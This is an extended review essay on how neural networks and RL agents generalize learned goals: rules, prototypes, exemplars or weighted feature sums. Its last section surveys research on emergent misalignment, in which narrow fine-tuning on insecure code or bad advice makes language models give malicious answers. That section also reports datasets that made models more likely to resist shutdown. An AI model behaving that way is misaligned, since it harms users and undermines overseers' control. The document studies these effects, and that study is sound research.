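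*Mechanisms of object recognition* describes Soto and Wasserman's test of blocking in pigeons. The pigeons first learned different responses to objects of the same kind, so they had to learn about individual objects. The researchers then dropped half the trials, so that all the remaining objects of one kind required the same response. The pigeons already knew the correct responses, so there was little error to drive learning about the features those objects shared. Error correction therefore predicts that the pigeons should generalize poorly to new objects of the same kind, even though they saw the typical features on every trial. The article presents these experiments as direct evidence for error-driven learning.

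Blocking is less well established in learning without reward or feedback. According to *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, some studies of people who learned regularities without trying found no clear evidence of it. Agents that learn from reward are more like the learners in experiments where blocking is better established.

### How much the order matters

Brown and Young also tested versions of the model with parts removed. The table shows each version's errors, first when it was fitted to all the agents and then when it was fitted only to agents with one target and used to predict those with two.

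| Version of the model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one target, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of targets | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Adds feature combinations, but features don't affect each other | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| Features don't affect each other | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last target | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

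Using only the last target made the predictions much worse, so the first target has a lasting effect. Ignoring the order of the targets hardly mattered when the model was fitted to all the agents. Brown and Young conclude that order affects preferences but explains only a small part of their variation, and that their model may not yet describe the effect very well.

This small difference isn't evidence that the agents average their targets. The version that ignores order still corrects errors, because it adjusts its weights to earn reward on both targets together. Order also can't matter for agents with one target, and it matters little when two targets have nothing in common. Only five of the eleven objects that could follow a given target share its colour or shape. Ignoring order worsened the predictions more, by about 9%, when the model predicted the behaviour of agents with two targets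 from that of agents with one.

Distractors provide another comparison with the prototype account. Suppose the target is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond. If features don't affect each other, the model's training rule raises the value of the cross shape in proportion to the probability that the agent misses the target, and lowers the value of the diamond shape in proportion to the probability that it reaches the distractor. Both objects are red, so the value of red changes by the difference, which is proportional to the probability that the agent reaches neither object. Red therefore stops gaining value once the agent always reaches one of the two.

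The result resembles Rosch and Mervis's finding about neighbouring categories. But here the shared feature loses influence because it doesn't help the agent avoid mistakes, and the agent doesn't need to keep a record of how common the feature is. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained with distractors. The error was 0.1535, compared with 0.3656 when assuming equal probabilities.

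### Do the features simply add up?

To find out how well any weighted sum could do, Brown and Young gave each agent its own best-fitting value for each feature, regardless of how it had been trained. The error fell to 0.1247. It fell further, to 0.0921, when they gave each agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects, which allows a red cross to be worth more or less than the sum of its colour and shape values.

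The first figure supports a weighted sum, since feature values alone achieve about 88% of the improvement from equal probabilities to separate values for every object. The remaining gap suggests that combinations of features matter too, but it probably exaggerates how much, because fitting 24 numbers to an agent will always match its choices at least as well as fitting ten, and neither figure comes from predicting held-out choices.

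The version of the model with feature combinations provides better evidence because it improved predictions for agents left out of the fitting. It gives an object such as a red cross a value for being both red and a cross, in addition to the values of its two features. Compared with the version in which features don't affect each other, it reduced the error from 0.1765 to 0.1605. On the left-out agents, the error fell from 0.1786 to 0.1637. So something about combinations helps predict what agents pursue.

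It's less clear what that is. The full model, which lets features affect each other but has no combinations, did better still. Brown and Young did not combine the two improvements in one model, so combinations may partly make up for the missing resemblances between features. They may also reflect that some objects were unusually easy or hard to see, regardless of what the agent had trained on.

The experiments were also limited to one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each object had just two features, which is a favourable case for a simple sum. Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent. They argue that the many symmetrical training sequences partly substitute for repeated seeds, since swapping red for blue, for example, gives a similar sequence. If seeds had determined preferences as strongly as they did in some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, one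 saliency matrix couldn't have predicted new agents so well. But without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from chance differences between agents and how much from the model.

### Learning about whole objects

John Pearce, the psychologist who wrote the review with Bouton, proposed a different theory of how animals learn about combinations of signals. In Rescorla and Wagner's theory, each signal forms its own connection with the outcome. In Pearce's configural theory, the animal stores the whole pattern of signals, which forms a single connection with the outcome. The more a new pattern resembles the stored one, the more strongly the animal responds. Prediction errors drive learning in both theories, so blocking and order effects alone can't show which is right.

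In Pearce's theory, the similarity of two patterns is the fraction of the first pattern's elements that the two share, multiplied by the fraction of the second's elements that they share. A red cross and a red diamond each have two elements, colour and shape, and share only the colour, so their similarity is ½ × ½ = ¼. If the outcome supports a strength of 1, an agent trained on a red diamond should give a red cross a strength of 0.25 before any training on it. Training on the red cross then has to add the other 0.75, which attaches to the red cross as a whole.

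The two theories predict different amounts of blocking. Under Pearce's theory, a blue cross would now be worth a quarter of 0.75, or 0.19, which is a quarter less than the 0.25 it would be worth if the agent had trained only on the red cross. Under Rescorla and Wagner's theory with equally salient features, the value of the cross would fall by half, from 0.5 to 0.25. Brown and Young's agents valued the later shape much less, which seems closer to Rescorla and Wagner's prediction, but the features were far from equally salient, so this evidence is weak.

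The evidence from animals is mixed. If a light and a tone have each been paired with an outcome separately, and responses to them add up, the response to both together should be stronger than to either alone. Rabbits trained to blink show this pattern, but pigeons shown two patterns on a screen generally don't. Animals can also learn that food follows A alone and B alone but not the two together, which a sum of A and B can't represent. Rescorla and Wagner accounted for this by adding an extra cue that exists only when A and B appear together. Brown and Young's feature combinations serve the same purpose.

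Pearce's theory is close to the exemplar account, because in both, learners judge new things by their similarity to remembered wholes. Both are hard to distinguish from a weighted sum when agents are trained on only one target. In Brown and Young's model, values add on the log-odds scale. The exemplar account multiplies similarities, but when there is only one remembered target, that product also becomes a sum on this scale. The model's success with these agents is therefore little evidence of whether they stored a list of weights or a single example.

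Agents trained on two targets allow a better test. Say an agent was trained on a blue diamond and a red cross. Swapping their colours gives a red diamond and a blue cross, so both pairs contain the same four features. If the agent values each object by a weighted sum of its features, the two pairs have the same total value whatever the weights, and the agent can't prefer both targets to both swapped objects.

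An agent that compares whole objects should prefer the old targets to the exchanged objects. With equally salient features and a similarity of 0.3 for each mismatch, the exemplar account gives each old target 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 and each exchanged object 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. No change of scale can remove this difference. The test needs no new training, because Brown and Young tested their agents on every pair of these four objects.

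## Networks tested for rules and similarity

Swapping features between two targets is one way to test whether a network responds to whole objects or adds up their parts. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted category-learning experiments from psychology to classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. They wanted to measure which feature a network learns more easily separately from whether it relies on one feature or on an input's overall similarity to its training examples. An ordinary conflict test mixes the two.

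### Three training sets and one test

In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle, a combination it has never seen. What differs is the training set:

| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond |
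| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond and purple circle |

In the cue conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner favours. In the zero shot condition, every training object is a diamond, so only colour predicts the name. Rule-based and similarity-based learners should both call the green circle a dax, so this condition mainly checks that the learner can apply what it knows about colour to an unfamiliar shape.

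Partial exposure adds a purple circle, which is a fep, to the zero-shot training set. Feps now come in both shapes, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule has evidence that shape doesn't matter and still classifies the green circle as a dax. A learner that goes by overall similarity has difficulty classifying the green circle, because it shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

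Dasgupta and colleagues call the feature that defines the category the discriminant and the other feature the distractor. Their two measures use the learner's accuracy on the combination left out of training, averaged over many runs:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Feature-level bias ranges from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to 0.5, when it always follows the discriminant. The propensity is 0 for a learner that follows a rule and increases the more partial exposure hurts performance.

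The first test of the measures used points in a plane, where neither feature was easier to learn. Logistic regression on the two coordinates had a propensity of about 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, had a high propensity, especially when similarity fell off quickly with distance. Neural networks were in between, and larger ones were closer to the Gaussian process.

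### Film reviews and faces

A more realistic test used film reviews. The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which appears in about half of all reviews and is equally common in positive and negative ones. On the left-out reviews, a small recurrent network was right 84% of the time in zero shot, 30.1% in partial exposure and 19.7% in cue conflict. Its feature-level bias was therefore about −0.3 and its propensity 0.54.

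The network did well on reviews containing "film" if it had never seen the word before, but scored 30.1% if it had seen the word only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. Similarity alone doesn't explain that score, because a learner that favored neither answer would have scored 50%. The cue-conflict result shows that the network also learned the word much more easily than the sentiment, and the propensity measure doesn't remove the effect of that bias.

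The face experiments address this problem by comparing six pairs of features. Dasgupta and colleagues trained ResNets on celebrity photographs with labels such as "male", "blond hair" and "mouth open". The propensity varied with feature-level bias across the pairs, but the fitted line was still positive at zero bias. So partial exposure hurt performance even when neither feature was easier to learn. Network size made no difference.

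A network can therefore improve when researchers remove some of its training data. A small ResNet trained to recognize men from photographs of everyone except blond men, who are rare in the dataset, classified 60.22% of blond men correctly. Accuracy rose to 75.12% when the researchers also removed blond women, which left no blond people in the training data. When the task was to recognize blond hair, removing the men who weren't blond raised accuracy on blond men from 49.78% to 68.16%.

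### The strength of the correlation

The strength of the correlation between the distractor and the category isn't enough to predict how the networks generalize. The correlation is 0.58 in partial exposure, while in zero shot the distractor never varies and so can't correlate with anything. To test whether this difference explains the networks' behavior, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation of 0.58 but a different mix of combinations. Face classifiers trained on one of these sets did about as well as those trained in zero shot.

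It's less clear that this supports similarity as the explanation. Keeping the correlation fixed required including some examples of the combination that the test was supposed to leave out. These examples made up a quarter of one category in the face experiment. In the experiment with points, they made up 1% or 10%, and the harm from partial exposure again shrank sharply. A few such examples would correct any learner that relied on the distractor, much as randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels made CoinRun agents run past it far less often.

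### Where a stored average would fall

In this work, "exemplar-based" covers any learner that relies on many features, so a high propensity doesn't rule out a prototype. In the task with points, one can calculate what a prototype would do.

Each group of points is centred at plus or minus 3 on both coordinates, with a scatter (standard deviation) of 1. The first coordinate is the discriminant, the second is the distractor, and the left-out group is at (3, 3). The simplest prototype model stores the average of each category and assigns a new point to the nearer average. In all three conditions, the correct category's average is at (3, −3), a squared distance of 36 from the test point. Only the other category's average moves:

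| Condition | Average of the wrong category | Squared distance to it | Margin for the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero shot | (−3, −3) | 72 | 36 |
| Partial exposure | (−3, 0) | 45 | 9 |
| Cue conflict | (−3, 3) | 36 | 0 |

In partial exposure, the wrong category has two equal groups, at (−3, 3) and (−3, −3), and its average lies between them, where there are hardly any points. A learner that compares the test point with the nearest remembered examples does not use that average. The nearest groups are at (3, −3) and (−3, 3), both at a squared distance of 36, so the two categories tie.

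With a scatter of 1, the model that stores averages would be right about 99.9% of the time in zero shot and 75% in partial exposure. Its propensity would be 0.25, between a rule and a set of examples, which is also where the neural networks fell. But if the scatter were a quarter as large, the same model would be right more than 99% of the time in partial exposure and would look like a rule.

Two extra test points would separate the accounts without relying on the scatter. Both use the partial-exposure training set:

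| Test point | Rule based on the discriminant | Nearest average | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Right | Right by 9 | Undecided |
| (3, 6) | Right | Wrong by 9 | Wrong |
| (6, 6) | Right | Right by 27 | Undecided |

Exaggerating the distractor misleads a learner that uses averages but not one that follows a rule. Exaggerating both features equally makes the average-based learner more accurate and leaves an example-based learner undecided.

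The film-review scores fit stored averages at least as well as stored examples. If the distractor is more salient, so that its coordinate is stretched by a factor k, stored averages give the right category a margin of 36 in zero shot, 36 − 27k² in partial exposure and 36 − 36k² in cue conflict. With k at 1.5, the margins are 36, about −25 and −45, which rank the conditions in the same order as the scores of 84%, 30.1% and 19.7%. A learner that used only the nearest examples would do equally badly in partial exposure and cue conflict. But one that summed its similarity to all its examples could do better in partial exposure, because fewer of the examples contain the misleading word, so the scores don't rule out stored examples.

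A weighted sum can also behave like a rule. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, yet its propensity was about 0. In partial exposure, the only linear weights that fit all three training groups exactly give the distractor no weight, and a learner that corrects its errors moves towards those weights. A low propensity is therefore evidence against weights taken from averages, but not against weighted sums in general. The distinction matters for Brown and Young's maze agents, whose preferences looked like a weighted sum shaped by error correction.

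### Partial exposure for an agent

Most of the agent experiments correspond to cue conflict, because the competing cues always appeared together in training. Moving the coin in CoinRun, or separating the line's colour from its shape in the maze with the gem, therefore measures feature-level bias but can't show how the network combines its cues.

A partial-exposure experiment needs both targets and objects that earn no reward. Brown and Young's mazes would suit it, since some already contained distractors. In every training maze, the target would be a red cross, and touching a diamond would end the episode without reward. One set of agents would encounter only red diamonds (zero shot), another only blue diamonds (cue conflict), and a third both red and blue diamonds (partial exposure). All three sets would then be tested with a blue cross.

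An agent might value each feature by how much more common it was among targets than among diamonds. It would then value the blue cross at 1 in zero shot, 0.5 in partial exposure and 0 in cue conflict. In partial exposure, the cross shape adds 1 because every target had it and no diamond did, and blue subtracts 0.5 because half the diamonds were blue. An agent that compares the blue cross with the nearest remembered objects should hesitate almost as much in partial exposure as in cue conflict. An agent with a shape rule, or with a weighted sum that training has fully corrected, should seek the blue cross at least as readily in partial exposure as in zero shot.

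If averages or examples determine the goal, showing an agent a wider variety of worthless objects could make its goal generalize worse, as adding photographs of blond women did for the face classifiers. The test would need a comparison with an invisible cross, as in the coin experiments, and separate results for each random seed. Zero-shot agents would also be seeing blue for the first time, which might make them avoid it. This effect would run counter to what a prototype predicts, so a worse result in partial exposure would be even stronger evidence for a prototype.

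### Weights and examples in the same model

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives mathematically how zero shot and partial exposure affect kernel models, which approximate very wide neural networks. A kernel model's output can be written as a weighted sum of features or as a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The two formulas give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could show that such a model had stored one and not the other.

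What varies is how strongly the model's internal representation encodes single features and how strongly it encodes their combination. Let S be the share devoted to each of two features. It can't exceed 0.5, at which point nothing is left for the combination. If the model's output on training examples has a margin of 1, its margin on the left-out combination is

zero shot: S / (1 − S)

partial exposure: 2S² / (1 − 2S²)

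When S is 0.5, both margins are 1 and the model behaves as if it followed a rule. When S is 0.25, the margins fall to 0.33 and 0.14. As S approaches 0, the model approaches a lookup table, which reproduces its training examples but makes no prediction for new combinations. Rule-like and exemplar-like behaviour are therefore two ends of one scale. In random networks with a common type of unit, greater depth moves the representation towards the lookup-table end.

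Lippl and Stachenfeld also prove that a kernel model's output for an unseen pair of features is always a sum of one value per feature. For pairs in its training set, the model can add an extra value specific to the pair. They tested these ideas on three kinds of trained image network, using tasks such as adding the values of two pictured digits. Sums of one value per feature predicted the networks' responses to new combinations well. The networks also underestimated the totals of new pairs, as the theory predicts when a network has partly memorized its training pairs. For example, if S is 0.4 and every training pair includes a zero, the theory predicts that the model will give 4 for a new pair whose true total is 6. The theory's exact formulas did not hold for these networks, whose representations changed during training.

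This complicates the four-combination test for agents. In training, every reward the CoinRun agent received came with a coin at the end wall, so that combination of cues could have an extra value that no new combination has. The test would then show an interaction even in an agent that adds up its cues everywhere else. Using a target pair that never occurred in training would avoid this.

### When networks use averages

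Since the 2022 results, studies from 2025 and 2026 have made it clearer when networks use rules, prototypes or examples, but they have not established any one of the three as the general answer. None of these studies tested an agent's goal with partial exposure.

The best evidence for prototypes comes from Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues' *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026). They trained networks on small images of digits, clothes and Japanese characters after replacing a share of the pixels with random values. The labels stayed correct, and the test images were clean. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three sets. At around 90%, the networks were as accurate as a classifier that picked the class whose average clean image was nearest.

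They also proved that very wide networks approach this rule as the corruption becomes severe. An image's score for a category then depends on how well it matches the category's average minus the average of all the images. Features that every category shares cancel out, as in Rosch and Mervis's account of typicality. This makes sense because when a single example contains almost no information, only what many examples have in common is reliable. With less corruption, the networks did better than they could have using the averages alone, so they must have learned something more. Game-playing agents usually receive clean images, so the proof is a poor guide to them.

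Averages can also appear inside a network that behaves as if it followed a rule. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes neural collapse, which occurs late in the training of classifiers. In the layer just before the output, a category's training examples converge on their average, and the network in effect chooses the category with the nearest average. But those averages are made of the features the network has learned rather than the ones a researcher would list. For example, if the earlier layers have discarded shape and kept only colour, the nearest average depends on colour alone.

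*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted objects into categories using representations taken from a language model. A method based on prototypes was the most accurate, at 90.87%. This shows that the representations group objects in a way that suits prototypes, but not that the model itself sorts objects by comparing them with an average.

### Rules first, exceptions later

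Small networks often behave as if they learned a simple rule before anything else. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad, then trained one network on each person's sequence of bugs. They had chosen the networks' settings to match overall human accuracy. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. When the bugs came in random order, 39.7% of the networks had learned only the one-feature rule by the end of training, and 41.3% had also learned the exceptions.

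In this task, though, a rule and a prototype give the same answers. Each category contains three ordinary bugs and one exception, and the exceptions make the other two features average out the same in both categories. The category averages therefore differ only in the feature that the rule uses, and a learner that picks the nearer average gets the six ordinary bugs right and both exceptions wrong. The early stage shows that the networks start with something simple, but not whether it is a rule or a prototype.

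Networks also learned exceptions more often when these became gradually more common during training: 51.4% of the networks learned them, compared with 29.2% when exceptions became rarer. Rubruck and colleagues explain that a network that has learned a good simple rule stops representing features the rule doesn't require, so those features then produce only weak learning signals. This could help explain why much longer training only slightly reduced maze agents' tendency to pursue a dish that usually held the cheese.

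The order in which a learner picks things up is also weak evidence of what it stores. A study of the language model GPT-2 found that it distinguished some classes of verbs slightly before it distinguished the verbs within each class, which suggested that it learned abstractions first. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same criteria to simulated learners that stored separate statistics for each verb and could not share information between verbs. One still appeared to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. Another appeared to learn either the classes or the individual verbs first, depending on how strongly single observations affected it. These results came partly from the criteria, since the test for classes compared distances with each other, while the test for individual verbs required distances to reach a fixed size.

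### Learning in the weights and in the prompt

Partial exposure has given its clearest results with transformers, which can learn through changes to their weights during training or from examples in their input while the weights stay fixed. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using artificial items with two features. Transformers trained on the examples always classified the left-out combination by the discriminant. When the examples were in the input instead, the transformers chose each of the two competing labels half the time.

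The result for examples in the input is evidence against stored averages, which would have favoured the right label. It also doesn't quite match the exemplar formula. With similarity at 0.3 for each mismatch, the formula gives the right label 61% of the time if the training items that share the discriminant appear twice as often as the others, and 43% if all items are equally common. Chan and colleagues tried both and saw the same pattern in both cases. The result for the weights is less decisive, because a learner that used averages would also choose the right label almost every time if the items in each group were similar enough.

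A goal acquired through reinforcement learning is stored in the weights, so the transformer results suggest that it should behave more like a rule or a corrected weighted sum than the face classifiers did. But learning in the weights doesn't guarantee a general rule. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) trained sequence models on text in which shape consistently defined object categories. The models perfectly recalled the features of objects they had seen, but they did so by matching sentence templates to features, without learning how nouns, kinds of feature and particular features were related.

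Newer work on learning from the input agrees with Chan and colleagues in part. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, trained a transformer on thousands of sorting problems and then gave it a new one with 14 items in two categories. At first, a prototype model and an exemplar model predicted its choices equally well, but the exemplar model became clearly better as the transformer gained experience. People doing the same task had started closer to the prototype model and also shifted towards the exemplar model. The task favoured memorization because it had few items and no simple rule separated the categories.

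Larger language models rely more on rules than smaller ones. Chan and colleagues gave models of several sizes verbal descriptions of coloured shapes. A model with 1 billion parameters behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner, while one with 70 billion was partly rule-based. They suggest that ordinary text contains many regularities that favour simple rules, and that only large models learn to generalize this way. They also made a small transformer follow rules in its input by training it on problems that required them.

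*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found an even stronger preference for rules in a GPT model. In its task, the number game, a player sees a few numbers and judges which others belong with them. The set might follow a mathematical rule, such as even numbers, or cover an interval, such as numbers near 20. In the best-fitting model, rules had a weight of 0.9 out of 1 for people and 1 for GPT. People were more willing to accept numbers close to the examples, but GPT's answers showed no such gradual effect of similarity.

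## Language models trained on narrow data

The game-playing agents learned about coins, cheese and crosses only from the training that rewarded them. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then trains further on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning on one feature could therefore bring back others that usually went with it in the pretraining text. A prototype would work the same way, with a few typical features bringing back the rest of a cluster.

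### Old bird names and insecure code

After Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). In a similar experiment, the training examples only matched numbers with places, such as 91 with Danzig, the German name for Gdańsk. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated this experiment on the open model Qwen3-14B, which began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted, although its training examples contained no nationalist text.

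The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful or malicious answers on many other subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of that model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

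Such side effects are not rare. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets that each made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including answering as if in the nineteenth century. They then trained five other models on each dataset. Of the nineteenth-century datasets, 85% affected all five models, compared with 72% of the whole collection, so the association must depend largely on the text rather than on the quirks of one model. But the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again.

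Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of these datasets found the side effects hard to predict. In 63% of cases they named a behaviour that the dataset induced, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues had deliberately searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so this is only weak evidence that the models' clusters differ from the ones people have in mind. Some of the effects may not involve a cluster. About two thirds of the datasets in the sample made a model more likely to resist being shut down, and Ye and colleagues think this happened because fine-tuning made the model engage with questions that it had previously met with disclaimers or stock refusals.

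### Features that change during fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GPT-4o's activity into a small number of active features out of a possible 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it.

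The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it was most active in speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine features in the top ten related to sarcasm.

A weighted sum of these features seems to explain the misbehaviour better than a rule with one decisive feature. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while adding a satire feature did produce factual errors. Training on absurdly bad advice raised the activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly bad advice raised that of a feature for understatement. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

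The internal change also began before the model's behaviour changed. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The model still scored zero for misalignment at that point, so a test of its answers alone would have missed the change. Clear misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the code examples.

Other models have similar features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security answers. Afterward, 17% to 35% of the models' responses were misaligned. Steering one model with a single feature raised the rate to 62%. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

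The names of these features may be misleading, though. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) studied one model with broad misalignment and another that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. The same feature had the strongest effect on both problems, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. It was most active in heated political argument, so they called it "provocative". An overheated style may link some of these behaviours as much as a malicious character does.

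### Typical features or the likeliest source

Marks and colleagues propose instead that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character is answering. Someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and someone who slips flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious. The model would then infer the most likely source of its data, which doesn't require a prototype.

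The two explanations are closer than they sound. Suppose a text could come from source A or source B, and that within each source its features occur independently. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of A = log prior odds of A + the sum over all features of log (frequency in A / frequency in B)

This is a weighted sum of features. A feature has a large weight if it is common in one source and rare in the other, which fits Rosch and Mervis's findings about neighbouring categories. With these weights, a prototype differs from a correct inference only in the first term, which represents how common each source was to begin with.

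*The persona selection model*, an online discussion of the proposal, includes a dispute over that term. One commenter objected that most people who write insecure code are just uneducated about security. The commenter argued that if models trained on such code had remained harmless, supporters of the theory could have claimed to have predicted it. Another participant replied that the flaws in the training examples look egregious or malicious, and that the bird names are harder to explain away. The commenter conceded the point about the bird names.

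A low rate of misalignment doesn't refute the inference account. Suppose 1 programmer in 1,000 is malicious and puts a flaw in 90% of answers, while everyone else does so in 30%. Each flawed example triples the odds of malice, so after seven in a row malice is the likelier explanation. Now suppose that another 1 programmer in 100 is careless and also leaves flaws in 90% of answers. However many flawed examples there are, a careless programmer remains ten times as likely as a malicious one. After many flawed examples, a model that chose a character in proportion to these odds would play the malicious one about 9% of the time, which is within the range that Betley and colleagues measured.

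A better test would control the pretraining text. It could include two kinds of invented author who use an odd spelling at the same rate. One kind would be ten times as common as the other, and each would have its own unrelated habits. After fine-tuning on the spelling alone, correct inference should mostly bring out the habits of the more common kind, while typicality alone would favour neither. The lack of a preference for the more common kind would therefore count against inference. A preference for it would be hard to interpret, because the network would also have had more practice at imitating that kind.

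Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the user explicitly asks for it. Inference explains this easily, since the request accounts for the flaws and they no longer suggest malice. In a simple sum, the request would need to have the same effect whether the code was secure or not. A sum can still fit the result, because secure code already produces almost no misalignment and the request can't lower it much further.

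Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B make the evidence less clear. The first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code presented as educational. But after 375 steps, the model trained on the insecure version gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. If the model was inferring intent, this had little effect on its answers by the end.

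### Distance from the average training example

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a prototype directly. They averaged a model's internal activity over the prompts it would later be fine-tuned on, and measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning the model, they scored how "evil" its answers to those 822 prompts were. The closer a prompt was to the average, the more "evil" the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean correlation between distance and score was −0.73.

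The measurements came from the model before fine-tuning, so they are real predictions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the pattern too. For three of their four datasets, but not for insecure code, part of the effect may have arisen because prompts near the average were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer.

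Closeness to an average does not establish that the model stored one, because prompts near the average will usually also be near many individual examples. Li and colleagues' main comparison doesn't separate these two kinds of closeness. Distance from the average also predicted almost nothing when they reworded the same question, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07. Finally, the average describes a kind of situation, whereas the prototype account of goals is about what an agent seeks.

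The results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply installs an evil character. When Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil and tested them on a broader set of prompts, the average correlation between distance and evilness was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. So the fine-tuned models misbehaved mainly in situations that resembled their training. An inference account could allow for this if the inferred character is narrower, such as someone who gives bad advice when asked for advice.

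Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. For models trained on bad medical advice, for example, sharing the advice task mattered more than sharing the medical topic, even though the topic might seem the more obvious resemblance.

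### Whether pretraining supplied the cluster

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. The model read identical answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The differences in its activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this shared component of its activity. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random component of the same size. Adding the shared component to a model not trained on the bad advice produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

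This is strong evidence that fine-tuning used something already in the model, at least in the one model tested. However, the removal also eliminated the bad advice that the training was supposed to teach, so it may have left the model unable to portray any bad character. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the structure may not have come from pretraining.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin more directly by searching a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Typical content is therefore not enough to evoke the cluster, and the form of the examples or the style of machine-written text must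 also matter.

Pretraining on human characters isn't necessary for this kind of spread. Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable answers, such as the last item of a sequence or the first. They arbitrarily labelled the second kind "misaligned". They trained the model to give the first kind of answer everywhere, then trained it to give the second kind for one combination of task and topic. The model began giving the second kind for other combinations too, although no villain or historical period connected these answers. For a hard task, the spread was wider when pretraining had contained more answers of the second kind, so a model can still learn part of the pattern from earlier training.

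The inference account predicts that bad answers on several unrelated subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same number on one subject, but this remains unsettled. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects. This difference could easily be due to chance, and one mixture of just two subjects reached 41.0%.

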